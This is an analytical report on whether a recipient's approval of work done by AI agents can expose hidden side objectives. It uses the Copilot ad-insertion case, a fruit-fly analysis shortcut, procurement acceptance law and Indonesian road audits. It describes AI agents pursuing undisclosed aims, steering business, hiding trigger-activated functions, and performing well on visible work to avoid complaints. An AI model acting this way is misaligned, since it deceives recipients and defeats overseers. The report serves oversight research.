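# Can recipient sign-off detect hidden side objectives in AI-delivered work?

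## What a sign-off is and what it can tell an overseer

A sign-off is a recipient's confirmation that delivered work is satisfactory. The recipient is the person or body that the work is for and that benefits from it, such as a homeowner with a new roof or a ministry with a new payroll system. AI agents increasingly deliver such work. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes a goal in plain words and pursues it with little supervision, running code, sending messages and changing files. People sign off on this work too, by clicking a button, merging the code, or just paying and moving on. An overseer is whoever has to make sure that the AI behaves acceptably across many such jobs, such as the company that trained it, a firm that deploys it, or a regulator. The overseer wants to know whether these sign-offs are evidence about undisclosed aims that the AI pursued, or about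 effects that nobody asked for.

Suppose the owner of a nine-room guesthouse asks an AI agent to build a website where guests can book and pay. Two hours later, the agent reports that it has finished. She opens the site on her phone, books a room for a made-up guest and pays with her own card. The money and the confirmation email both arrive, and the photographs look good. She approves the work, and she is right to do so given what she has seen.

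### Defects, side effects and hidden side objectives

Suppose anyone who types the right web address can read the guest list, including phone numbers. This is an ordinary defect with no aim behind it. She asked for a working booking site, and a working one keeps guests' details private.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes real counterparts. The Israeli security firm Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible items that people had made with Lovable, Replit and similar tools, which let users without engineering training build software. About 5,000 held sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital's app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. The toolmakers disputed how much of this was a fault. Replit's chief executive said that users choose whether an app is public, and Base44 said that owners had deliberately published two of the apps. Still, the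 researchers found that some tools made apps public by default, and it is hard to believe that the hospital wanted those summaries on the open web. The apps presumably did what their makers wanted, but it took outside researchers to notice that they also exposed sensitive data.

Suppose instead that the booking site works perfectly, but that the agent changed the settings of the guesthouse's internet domain to get the confirmation emails working. The change stopped all mail to the owner's brother, who runs a bicycle-hire business on the same domain. His lost mail is an unintended side effect. A side effect is any change that the work causes and the recipient did not ask for, whether intended or not. The brother is an outsider, someone the work affects but who neither ordered nor received it. His sister may approve the site days before he works out why he is getting no mail.

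Or suppose that the site takes card payments through a company that charges 2% while its rivals charge 1.5%, and that the agent picked this company because its training or instructions steer it towards sending business there. Nobody told the owner. That is a hidden side objective, an aim that the AI pursues alongside the requested task without disclosing it to the recipient. It might come from the developer, from an attacker who tampered with the system, or from training that went wrong. Calling it an "aim" need not imply that the AI has an inner life. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023), assumes only that such a system can be modelled as having goals, and this report needs no stronger assumption.

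The payment company also shows why these categories are hard for the owner to tell apart. An agent with no ulterior aim might have chosen the same company because its instructions for programmers were the easiest to follow, and the two websites would then be identical. The agents would differ in their reasons for the choice, and therefore in what they will do for the next customer. A clumsy choice may or may not recur, but a system that steers business will do it again for every customer who asks. An overseer should therefore care about the half a percent, even though the owner might not.

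A mild and disputed real case occurred in March 2026. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a colleague of the developer Zach Manson used Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, to correct a typo in a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code with a description for reviewers. Copilot corrected the typo but also added a line to the description recommending that readers launch Copilot tasks through Raycast, a commercial productivity app. A search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests. Martin Woodward, a vice president at GitHub, denied that this was advertising and said a "programming logic issue" had put a product tip in the wrong place. Manson called it an ad, as did most of the readers who voted in Windows Central's small poll. On either account, nobody had asked for the line, and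 a reviewer could not determine its purpose by rereading the pull request.

### Why overseers look to sign-off, and two views of it

Sign-off is attractive because it takes the overseer almost no effort, since the recipient inspects the work and would have done so anyway. The recipient also has a stake in the result. The guesthouse owner loses bookings if the site fails, and she knows her rooms, prices and guests far better than any auditor would. Sign-off is also already common wherever people buy work from one another, so no one has to invent a procedure or persuade anyone to follow it.

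*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists an "acceptance decision" among the typical evidence that delegated work has succeeded. The same row of its table gives the contractor's competence, incentives and private actions as things that usually stay hidden, so a sign-off may not reveal them. Research has done little to close this gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that people in the field regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, but that most of the literature consists of either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

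OpenAI's white paper is an early, guarded statement of the hopeful view. It discusses approval before the fact, in which the agent describes an action it is about to take and waits for the user to authorise it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A request for approval would have prevented this, because anyone can see that a plane ticket is not a baking supply. Shavit and colleagues worry about less obvious cases, where the user needs enough context to understand what an action implies and, when facing many requests, has to decide each one quickly. They ask how to keep such reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp". They also foresee an agent that gets around a prohibition by emailing a third person and persuading them to do the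 forbidden act, while concealing the possible consequences from the user. For actions that are easier to reverse and do not merit an interruption, they suggest a ledger that the user can read afterwards.

A sign-off is more like reading a ledger afterwards than authorising a purchase, because it comes after the work is finished. Any value it has to an overseer is as evidence, since it cannot stop the plane ticket from being bought or restore the brother's lost mail.

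In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh doubt that users can oversee agents under present conditions. They say a user needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it did, have real control over how it works, and be able to step in before damage spreads. They argue that builders mostly supply the ability to step in, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. They say that checking the output may be the "shallowest form" of oversight for agents, since it can miss how the output came about.

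Their best example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there asked an agent to analyse video of fruit flies under a small light and compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly, whose track happened to have a lot of labelled data, to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The output file was tidy and the numbers fell within the scientists' tolerance, so at first they believed that the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only by going through the steps it had taken. They were experts who knew the right procedure, but the result showed no sign of a problem. This is one episode from one laboratory, and nothing suggests that the agent had a hidden aim. But if the result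 gave experts no sign of the shortcut, a similar result could as easily give no sign of a hidden aim.

A guesthouse owner signing off on a website is not going to read the record of the work as well, because even a small task can produce a long log. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

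The two documents differ more on who should deal with the facts than on the facts themselves. Shavit and colleagues treat user approval as one of several layers of protection, and giving users enough context as an open design problem. Passi and Singh think the industry has so far left that problem unsolved and left users to take the blame for failures they had no way to see, so they want builders and deployers to do more of the work. OpenAI has itself moved some way in this direction. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) observe that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and they describe a second agent that reviews the commands instead. Neither the white paper nor the Data & Society report gives a figure for how often people who approve finished work catch something hidden in it, which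 depends on several separate things going right.

### Four steps to an objection

Sign-off can expose a hidden side objective only if a trace of it reaches the recipient, and the recipient recognises what it is, minds it, and reports it to someone who can act. If any of these steps fails, the side objective is missed.

In the guesthouse case, the trace is the fee on the payment company's monthly statement. Many hidden aims would leave less. If the agent had made the site send a copy of each guest's email address to a server abroad, the owner would have had nothing to look at, however careful she was. The fruit-fly analysis failed at the same point, because the evidence was only in the log, not in the output.

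Recipients can recognize a problem only if they have something to compare the work with. The owner sees a 2% fee and assumes that is what card payments cost. She would have to know what other companies charge to find the fee odd. To suspect a motive, she would need some idea of what the agent chose for other people, and only the overseer can collect that information.

She may also learn all this and not mind. With nine rooms, the difference is a few hundred a year, and she got a good website in an afternoon. The stake that made her seem a good witness now limits her usefulness to the overseer, because she minds what harms her own interests. An aim that harms only strangers, or even benefits her, may give her no reason to object.

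The last step is reporting the problem. An annoyed owner might switch payment companies herself and tell nobody. Evidence on ordinary purchases gives some idea of how often this happens. According to the research organisation NatCen's summary of the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Consumer detriment survey 2024*, consumers took no action in 22% of the incidents where a purchase had caused them trouble. When they did act, they contacted the seller or service provider in 75% of cases. These figures are fairly encouraging, but they cover only problems that consumers had noticed and thought worth mentioning in a survey. A complaint to the seller also helps an overseer only if the seller is the overseer or passes it on.

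The Copilot case passed all four steps. The trace was a plain English sentence that named the product it promoted. According to heise online, the tips appeared both in pull requests that Copilot had created and in ones it had only edited. TechSpot (2026) reported that Manson was troubled most by Copilot altering someone else's text. How much people minded therefore seems to have depended on where the sentence appeared as well as on what it promoted. Manson complained in public, and GitHub soon switched the feature off. Nobody knows how many people had seen the same line before him and let it pass.

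The legal sociologists Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described a similar sequence by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. The injured person comes to see the experience as an injury ("naming"), holds somebody responsible for it ("blaming"), and asks that party for a remedy ("claiming"). In their example of shipyard workers with asbestosis, the men who installed insulation took it for granted for years that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job, and claims for compensation began only once they stopped seeing this as normal. Blaming is a useful addition to the four steps above because a recipient can notice harm and resent it but attribute it to the wrong cause, as the guesthouse owner might by blaming the banks.

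Felstiner and colleagues concluded that most injuries drop out at the early stages, before anyone outside hears of them. They also saw that this is hard to study, because finding workers who do not know they are ill requires asking about symptoms, and asking may change what the workers perceive. An overseer who calls a thousand website owners to ask whether their payment company seems suspicious faces the same problem. One way around it is to plant known defects in deliveries and count the objections.

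### How far a sign-off should move an overseer

We can calculate how strong this evidence is. Let p be the probability, before anyone has looked at the work, that a delivery contains a hidden side objective. The detection rate, d, is the share of deliveries with a hidden side objective to which recipients object. The false objection rate, f, is the share of deliveries without one to which they object. A "false" objection may still be valid, such as one about a broken calendar, and is false only as a sign of a hidden side objective.

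Deliveries that contain a hidden side objective and still get a sign-off make up a share p(1 − d) of the total. Deliveries that contain none and get a sign-off make up (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hidden side objective after a sign-off is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of deliveries contain a hidden side objective, and that recipients object to 20% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 deliveries, 100 contain a hidden side objective, and recipients object to 20 of them and approve 80. They object to 495 of the other 9,900 and approve 9,405. A sign-off therefore lowers the probability that a delivery contains a hidden side objective from 1% to 0.84% (80 of 9,485 sign-offs). An objection changes the probability more, raising it to 3.9% (20 of 515 objections).

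The same result has a shorter form. A sign-off multiplies the odds of a hidden side objective by (1 − d)/(1 − f), here 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Everything that a sign-off contributes is in that ratio. The starting value p has to come from somewhere else, and for today's AI systems there is no agreed figure for it. With p at 1% and f at 5%, other detection rates give these results:

| Detection rate d | Probability after a sign-off | Probability after an objection |
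|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 1.03% | 0.40% |

To cut the probability roughly tenfold, recipients would have to catch nine in ten hidden aims. That would be difficult because catching one requires four successive steps. If each step succeeds 63% of the time given that the one before it did, all four succeed only about 16% of the time. Adding the 5% of deliveries to which recipients object on ordinary grounds brings d to about 20%, the figure in the example.

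Hardly anyone has measured d for finished work. For approvals of single actions, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic had an interest in a low number, because it published these figures to support replacing such prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were working on a practice project that was not theirs. But the testers could see the command on the screen, whereas a hidden aim in finished work need not be visible to the recipient.

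Several sign-offs can give an overseer stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Suppose that one AI system either has a certain hidden aim in all its deliveries or has it in none. With the figures from the example, ten independent sign-offs would lower the probability that it has the aim from 1% to about 0.18%. But recipients tend to miss the same thing for the same reason. If the site sends guests' addresses abroad and no owner has any way of seeing it, further approvals add nothing to the first, even if there are thousands of them.

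That is the situation in the third row of the table, where d equals f. Recipients object equally often to work with and without a hidden aim, because their objections are all about broken calendars and ugly photographs. The ratio is therefore 1, and the overseer's estimate stays at 1% whatever the recipients report. Even a 95% approval rate would not help, because customers are judging only the visible work and would be just as content with a system that steered every one of their payments.

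The detection rate can even fall below f. An AI with a hidden side objective has a reason to avoid complaints, because an owner who investigates a faulty calendar may also come across the payment settings. Suppose such an AI therefore does the visible task unusually well, and recipients object to only 2% of its deliveries, compared with 5% of other deliveries. A sign-off then raises the probability of a hidden side objective from 1% to 1.03%. An objection lowers it to 0.40%, because a visible mistake is now weak evidence against a hidden side objective.

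A rise of three hundredths of a percentage point is no reason to distrust good work, and the reversal happens only if systems with hidden aims outperform honest ones on the visible task. Honest systems may do just as well. However, rewarding sign-offs during training could create a gap between the two, because it rewards an AI for whatever makes recipients approve. An overseer who has not measured d and f for that kind of work therefore cannot be sure whether a sign-off should raise or lower the estimate.

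## Acceptance in US government purchasing

The US federal government, which the White House budget office calls the world's largest buyer (OMB 2026), can check a delivery far more thoroughly than a guesthouse owner can. It can write detailed requirements, place inspectors in a supplier's factory and send samples to a laboratory. Its officials and suppliers have argued before judges for decades about what signing for a delivery settles. The rules they argue over include provisions for defects that no reasonable inspection would find.

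### From requirements to payment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Its *Part 46* (2026) deals with quality. Its *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026) is a standard clause that officials put into larger fixed-price contracts for goods.

When the US government orders, say, 500 field radios, the contract sets out the technical requirements, such as range, weight and battery life. The supplier must run an inspection system that the government finds acceptable, keep records of its inspections, and offer only radios that it has inspected and found to conform. Officials may also inspect and test the radios themselves, including during production. The contracting officer, who has authority over the contract, then accepts or rejects the delivery. By accepting it, usually by signing a certificate, the officer acknowledges that the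 radios meet the contract's requirements for quality and quantity. Ownership passes to the government, and the supplier gets paid.

A signature does not always mean the officer found nothing wrong. Under Part 46, an officer may accept goods with a serious known fault for reasons such as urgency, after technical staff have advised that the goods are safe and will serve their purpose. The government then normally pays less for them.

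Inspection is also much lighter for some purchases. For commercial services, the FAR leaves all inspection and testing before delivery to the supplier, and a subscription to a widely sold AI service would probably fall under that rule. When officials inspect a small purchase themselves, they normally check its type, quantity, condition and packaging, and whether it works if that is easy to tell. Complex items get more attention because some of their qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item", so somebody has to establish them step by step during the work. The fruit-fly scientists similarly had to go through their agent's steps to find its shortcut.

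### When acceptance is final

Under the FAR clause, acceptance is "conclusive" except for latent defects, fraud, "gross mistakes amounting to fraud" and anything else the contract provides for. Otherwise, the government cannot later hold the contractor responsible for a fault in work it accepted.

*Post-Acceptance Liability for Latent Defects, Fraud and Gross Mistakes Amounting to Fraud* (Holt, 1978) explains this as a bargain. A private buyer generally has no right to inspect throughout production but can still sue over bad work after accepting it. The government got a broad right to inspect and, warranties aside, gave up almost all remedies after acceptance. It kept remedies for defects that inspection cannot ordinarily find. Holt, an Air Force lawyer, wrote the thesis partly to ask whether those exceptions were of much use to the government.

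A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance, that the accepting officials did not know about, and that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Any other defect present at acceptance is patent, even if nobody noticed it. In the decisions collected in *Latent Defects*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, officials who skipped a reasonable test were in the same position as officials who had seen the fault and signed anyway.

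What counts as a reasonable inspection depends on the purchase. In a 1968 case, the government had bought 456 steam cleaners whose pumps were not corrosion-resistant as required. The contracting officer argued that normal inspection does not involve taking a cleaner apart. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes over defence contracts, ruled that the defect was patent, meaning that a reasonable inspection would have found it. The government had specified the materials in an order worth about $347,000, so the board presumed it had some way to check them. Ten years later the board reached the opposite conclusion about wall panelling that lacked a required fire treatment. A laboratory could have tested the panels, but the supplier had stated on the invoice and in person that they met the requirement, and the board thought it reasonable to believe him.

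The panelling decision is a sensible way to share out losses, since a supplier should not profit from a false assurance. But it also lets an official meet the legal standard of reasonable inspection by trusting the supplier. An overseer therefore learns very little from such a sign-off about whether the supplier is trustworthy.

The government must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: a defect existed, it was there at acceptance, it caused the failure, and a reasonable inspection would have missed it. Holt describes how often the government failed to do this. In one case it relied on a long record of centrifuge breakdowns, but the board would not infer a defect because there were other possible causes. In another, the government proved that a supplier had miswired part of a computer's printer, but not that the wiring had caused the computer to fail.

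### Two disputes over accepted equipment

*Absent Timely Revocation, Government Acceptance Is Conclusive*, a 2020 article by the law firm Bradley, describes a dispute over thermal sights for armoured vehicles. The government had accepted the sights and later contended that some were defective. Because it had declined to include a warranty in the contract, it could undo its acceptance only by proving a latent defect and revoking within a reasonable time after it found the defect, or could have found it with ordinary diligence. The board held that the government had not shown this and ruled for the supplier without a full hearing.

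The government had waited too long to complain about the sights, so its acceptance stood and the board did not need to decide whether they worked.

The government's claims about late delivery went differently. The supplier admitted that 132 sights had arrived late but argued that the government had accepted them. The board let that claim go ahead, because a buyer can accept late goods and still seek compensation for the delay. Even late delivery, which is easy to notice, can be hard to prove without good records. The government lost a smaller claim over 15 sights for which it had paid extra to get early delivery, because it had no competent evidence that they were late.

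The government did establish a latent defect in a 1972 case against Triple "A" Machine Shop, which had repaired aircraft fuelling stations and some remote operating devices. According to Holt, the machinery ran satisfactorily for an hour and a half at the contractor's plant, but defects appeared as soon as the government started it up at its own shipyard. The machines had not run in between, so the board concluded that the defects must have been there all along. Cohen Seglias adds that the faults were inside sealed units, and that the board did not think a reasonable test included opening them. The board also considered an hour of government inspection a day enough for such an experienced contractor.

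So the sign-off was wrong even though nobody on the government's side had been careless. The inspectors ran a sensible test, and the machines passed it. In a similar case about sealed clutches, many of the faults could have been found only by running the clutches past their required 500 hours of service until they broke, and that test would have destroyed what the government was buying.

These cases show that careful recipients miss defects, but they cannot be used to estimate a detection rate. They reached a tribunal only because someone eventually found the defect. The record omits hidden defects that nobody found and the many deliveries in which inspection worked.

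### When the supplier explains the test

The exception for gross mistakes amounting to fraud can arise from very ordinary facts. *Bar Ray Products, Inc. v. the United States* (1964), a Court of Claims case, concerned 22 portable sets of trays for developing photographs, which the government bought in 1953 for $26,046. Each set had a cooler that was supposed to cool the water in the trays from 100°F to 68°F within 90 minutes in a 130°F room.

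The government's inspector was a chemist who specialised in drugs and medical supplies and spent about a day a week at the plant. He did not know the performance requirements. A production manager he knew only as "Dutch" set up one unit at room temperature with tap water in the trays, and the water reached 68°F. Dutch told him this was how the test was meant to be done, and the inspector "took [his] word for it". The inspector had also noticed several departures from the specification, but Dutch falsely assured him that the contracting officer had approved them. The inspector accepted the sets, and the government paid for them.

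About eight months later, another inspection found faults. In a 1956 test, in a room at only 100°F, a unit failed to cool the water below 76°F. Ten years after delivery, the court agreed that the acceptance did not bind the government. It let the government keep the purchase price, which had by then been withheld from payments on other contracts, provided that the government returned the sets.

The inspector witnessed a real test and reported the result honestly, but his sign-off was worthless because the supplier had chosen the test. Anyone who approves an AI agent's work after watching it pass checks the agent wrote runs the same risk, even if the agent isn't trying to mislead them. In the Bar Ray case, the tribunal found that the company's management, apart from the plant manager, had no sign until 1956 that the units would fall short.

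### What a sample can find

Inspectors often test a sample because testing every item costs too much. Suppose that 5% of the radios in a very large lot have a random fault that testing always reveals. Each radio tested has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that 20 radios all pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A sample of 20 therefore has about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty radio, and a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance.

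Sampling is much less likely to catch rare faults. In a 1973 case that Cohen Seglias describes, 16 of the 11,967 bolts holding a structure together were too small. A random sample of 20 bolts would have had about a 2.6% chance of including a bad one, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of roughly 2,040. The contract specified a torque wrench check that would easily have found the bad bolts, but the court upheld a finding that visual inspection was reasonable and the defect was latent. Two years earlier, the board had called 385 wrongly sized pins a patent defect because a random sample could have revealed the problem.

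All of this arithmetic assumes that a test reveals the fault whenever the fault is there. Imagine instead that every radio broadcasts its location after it receives a particular code. Nobody sends the code during the test, so every radio passes. If q is the chance that testing one radio reveals the function, and the tests are independent, then testing n radios reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

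When q is zero, so is the result, whether the inspectors test 20 radios or all 500.

They could try sending random codes, but they would be unlikely to find the right one. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million different guesses would have a 0.02% chance of including it. Examining the circuits and the software would make more sense. The same is true of any program that exists in identical copies, because repeating a test on a second copy reveals almost nothing new. Users accepted both SolarWinds and XZ Utils with an attacker's code inside, so the danger is not just theoretical.

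### Missing features and additional ones

A tester checks a product against the requirements in its specification. If a contract requires a radio with a range of ten kilometres, the tester measures the range and fails the radio if it reaches only six. But the specification doesn't list functions that nobody asked for, so the tester doesn't look for them. The tester might find such a function by accident, but only if it interferes with a listed requirement, for example by draining the battery too fast.

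Buyers can also write prohibitions into a specification. The Bar Ray contracts, for example, required a thermostat that prevented the heater and the cooler from running at the same time. Such a requirement works well for a fault that an engineer can foresee, but listing everything a radio must not do is much harder. A broad ban, such as one on any transmission that the user did not start, covers more cases and gives the buyer grounds to complain later. However, a tester cannot confirm that the radio complies by watching it stay silent for an afternoon.

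The legal definition of a defect has the same gap. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) defines a defect, for its warranty rules, as a condition or characteristic that does not comply with the contract. Holt describes a case in which a compressor failed to work over rough terrain. The board found no defect under the clause because the failure was one of design and the contract had specified performance without alerting the supplier that the compressor needed to work over such terrain. By the same reasoning, an additional function that breaks no requirement might not be a defect, although a supplier who lied about it could still face a fraud claim.

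This matters for AI work because most people give AI agents instructions far less detailed than a defence contract. The guesthouse owner didn't specify a payment company, so an agent that steers her business to a favoured one has met every requirement she set.

Under Part 46, officials should still check goods for substitution or fraud at the destination, even when the goods have already passed inspection elsewhere. This helps when a supplier ships cheaper parts than the ones it showed the inspector, but it helps less when the radio with the unwanted function is the one the supplier always meant to deliver.

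### Remedies after acceptance, and the rewritten rules

When one of the exceptions applies, the government can require the supplier to correct or replace the goods, or to refund a fair part of the price. It can also buy a warranty, which gives it a right to repairs for a stated period even after it has accepted the goods. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text, like the older rules, requires officials deciding whether to buy a warranty to consider how hard it is to find defects before acceptance. They must also consider whether there is a workable system for reporting defects, since a right to repairs is useless if users never tell the contracting office that the equipment has failed.

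Without a warranty or another remedy, the government may be able to do little more than try to persuade the supplier to fix the problem. In that case, the Department of War instructs its contracting officers to notify the supplier in writing and request a free repair or replacement.

A warranty gives users more time to discover faults through ordinary use. That would have helped with the thermal sights, and delayed confirmation of AI work is based on the same idea. But extra time does not help detect a function that never causes the user problems.

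The government is rewriting the whole FAR. The FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, posted a new Part 46 on 21 August 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 9, 33, 46*, 2025). This is model text for agencies to use until formal rules replace it, and the Department of War has used it since 1 February 2026. The council cut some material, including a separate list of the contractor's responsibilities. But the clause in *Part 46* (2025) still makes acceptance conclusive with the same exceptions, and is still dated August 1996. The official codified version, as updated in March 2026, has the same wording.

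The formal rules are not finished. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a running account by the law firm Wiley, lists proposals for 20 parts of the regulation in June and another 16 in September, with the rest due before the end of 2026. Part 46 was in neither batch, so the council has not yet proposed a permanent version of it.

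## Indonesian village roads: what residents noticed and what engineers measured

Finding out how often recipients miss something requires measuring all the work, not just the work that ended in a dispute. The economist Benjamin Olken did this for village roads on the Indonesian island of Java in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The residents wanted a road, and the local committees that built it often reported spending far more than it had cost. Taking the difference was a hidden side objective.

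### Building and approving a road

The roads were part of the Kecamatan Development Project, a national programme that used a World Bank loan to pay for projects in about 15,000 villages a year. Olken studied 608 villages between September 2003 and August 2004. A typical village received about $8,800, more than the village government normally spent in a year. The villages in the study used the money to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could still use it in the rainy season. An elected committee, rather than a contractor, bought the materials, hired the workers and kept the accounts.

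Residents had to approve the spending while the work was under way. The committee started with 40% of the money. To get the next 40%, it had to explain to an open village meeting how it had spent the first instalment and get the meeting to approve the accounts. It had to do the same for the last 20%. Residents therefore had more power than most recipients, because they could block the remaining payments.

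In practice, only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually attended the meetings, and most belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head sent the invitations. A head who expected awkward questions could therefore invite mostly his supporters.

### Measuring the missing money

A committee could steal by asking a supplier for a receipt that overstated the price or the amount of gravel, and then sharing the difference. Many villagers worked for free, and the committee could also charge the project for their labour.

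After each road was finished, Olken's engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places along it and measured the sand, rocks and gravel in them. They combined these measurements with the road's length and width to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village, and asked workers about their hours and pay. The committees did not know the engineers were coming.

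Some material disappears without any theft, for example when sand blows off a truck. Olken therefore built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material, and had engineers measure them in the same way to see how much loss was normal. He then calculated

missing expenditures = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

If a committee reported $8,000 and the engineers could account for only $6,300, the result is 0.24, which Olken treats as roughly 24%. The measure slightly overstates the gap, which is 21% of the reported cost in this example. The average across the villages was also about 24%. That average depends on the allowance for normal losses, so Olken puts more weight on the differences between villages.

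### What residents suspected

Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared the engineers' results with what 3,691 residents of 477 of these villages believed. The other villages dropped out mostly because he could not match their accounts to a road the engineers had measured. When the roads were at least 80% complete, interviewers asked residents how likely corruption in the project was. About 64% answered "none", 21% said low, and fewer than 1% said high or very high. Another 9% did not answer, and Olken counted them as suspicious because many seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption. On that basis, about 36% of residents suspected some corruption.

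Residents were only slightly more suspicious where more money was missing. A 10% rise in missing expenditures, such as from 24% to 26.4%, was associated with a 0.3 percentage point rise in the probability that a resident suspected any corruption, or 0.8% of the 36% average.

If we extend this estimate in a straight line, about 33% of residents would suspect corruption in a road with nothing missing (the false objection rate), compared with 36% for an average road (the detection rate). Suppose an overseer thinks a road is equally likely to have nothing missing or to have the average amount missing. One resident reporting no corruption would lower the probability of theft from 50% to 49%. Eight independent residents all reporting none would lower it to 41%, but neighbours who look at the same gravel surface are not independent.

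Even this overstates how well residents detected missing money, because Olken had adjusted for how suspicious each person was in general, using questions such as how corrupt they thought Indonesia's president was. An overseer who sees only a sign-off could not make this adjustment, and without it the link between suspicion and missing money was weaker and not statistically significant.

Errors in the engineers' measurements could have hidden a stronger link. To check this, Olken split each road's core samples and price quotes in half and used one half to correct for errors in the other. The correction made the link only slightly stronger.

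Residents also voiced their suspicions much less often in public. According to Olken's records, a problem that might involve corruption came up at only 7% of village meetings. At 3% of meetings, attendees agreed on a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

### Did officials steal where residents could not look?

Residents were more likely to suspect corruption where the committee had reported inflated prices, but inflated quantities made no statistically significant difference. Villagers commonly know what gravel costs, whereas even a trained engineer finds it hard to tell how much gravel is in a road without careful measurement.

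Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities. On average, reported quantities were about 27% above the engineers' estimates (a log difference of 0.24), while reported prices were about 1% below the surveyors' prices. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately chosen the kind of theft that residents were least able to detect.

This is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Auditors can also check prices more easily than quantities, so the officials may have been hiding the theft from auditors rather than from residents. Some theft through prices may also have gone unmeasured, because a committee that got a 10% bulk discount but reported the ordinary market price could keep the difference without the surveyors noticing. Some committees did inflate their prices, and Olken guesses that they did not realise how easily residents would notice.

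A better test would be to show residents of some villages, but not others, how many truckloads were delivered, and see whether theft moved from materials to wages. But the officials' motives matter less for interpreting residents' approval than where the money went, and residents were best at checking the part of the accounts where almost nothing was missing.

A thin road also looks fine at first. After talking to the programme's engineers, Olken assumed that each 1% of materials stolen shortens a road's life by about a tenth of a year. Most of the harm to residents would therefore come years after they had approved the accounts.

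### Trust and suspicion

People in the same village were judging the same road, so differences in how corrupt they thought the project was must come from the people themselves. Olken (2006) reports in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, the working paper version of the perceptions study, that residents of the hamlet where the road was built were 11 percentage points less likely to suspect corruption than other villagers. Relatives of the project's leader were 5 points less likely to suspect it. Suspicion rose by a little under one point with each year of schooling.

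Olken cannot tell which of these groups was closer to the truth. But the 11-point gap is more than three times the estimated gap between a road with nothing missing and an average one. The people who lived beside the road were the least suspicious, though they probably gained the most from it and had the best view of the work. They may have known the builders better, or just been pleased to have a road.

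An overseer who relied on residents' suspicions could even have looked in the wrong villages. Residents of ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, but the engineers found less money missing there. Mixed villages were rare. Only 9% of the sampled villages had more than a one-in-twenty chance that two random residents came from different ethnic groups. The differences were still large and statistically significant.

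Olken's explanation is that distrust makes people watch more closely, which discourages theft. In the more ethnically mixed villages, 36% of residents said they trusted their neighbours, compared with 52% elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings on the accounts was 22% higher. Ethnic mix was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the villages could explain the pattern. If Olken is right, though, some recipients approve work because they trust the builder, and that trust makes it easier for the builder to cheat them.

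### Certain audits and wider invitations

Olken also ran an experiment in the 608 villages. Before construction began, his team announced in nearly half of them, chosen at random, that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect the project. The usual chance of an inspection was about 4%. The auditors would check the accounts, visit the road and read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

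Missing expenditures were 27.7% in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with one. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were 8 or 9 percentage points, although one method gave 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Low-cost features of the roads, such as the shape of the rocks, did not improve. This suggests that missing expenditures fell because the committees stole less, not because they became better builders.

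The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the reduction. In most villages, the auditors came only after the engineers had finished measuring, and the reduction there did not differ significantly from that in villages the auditors had also visited earlier. The reduction occurred even though people often considered the audit agency corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a research centre's summary of the trial.

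The auditors had trouble with finished roads too. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts. Their scores for a road's physical condition did not predict how much money was missing, but their scores for its paperwork did. A specialist who inspects only the finished product may therefore do little better than the recipient at finding a hidden aim.

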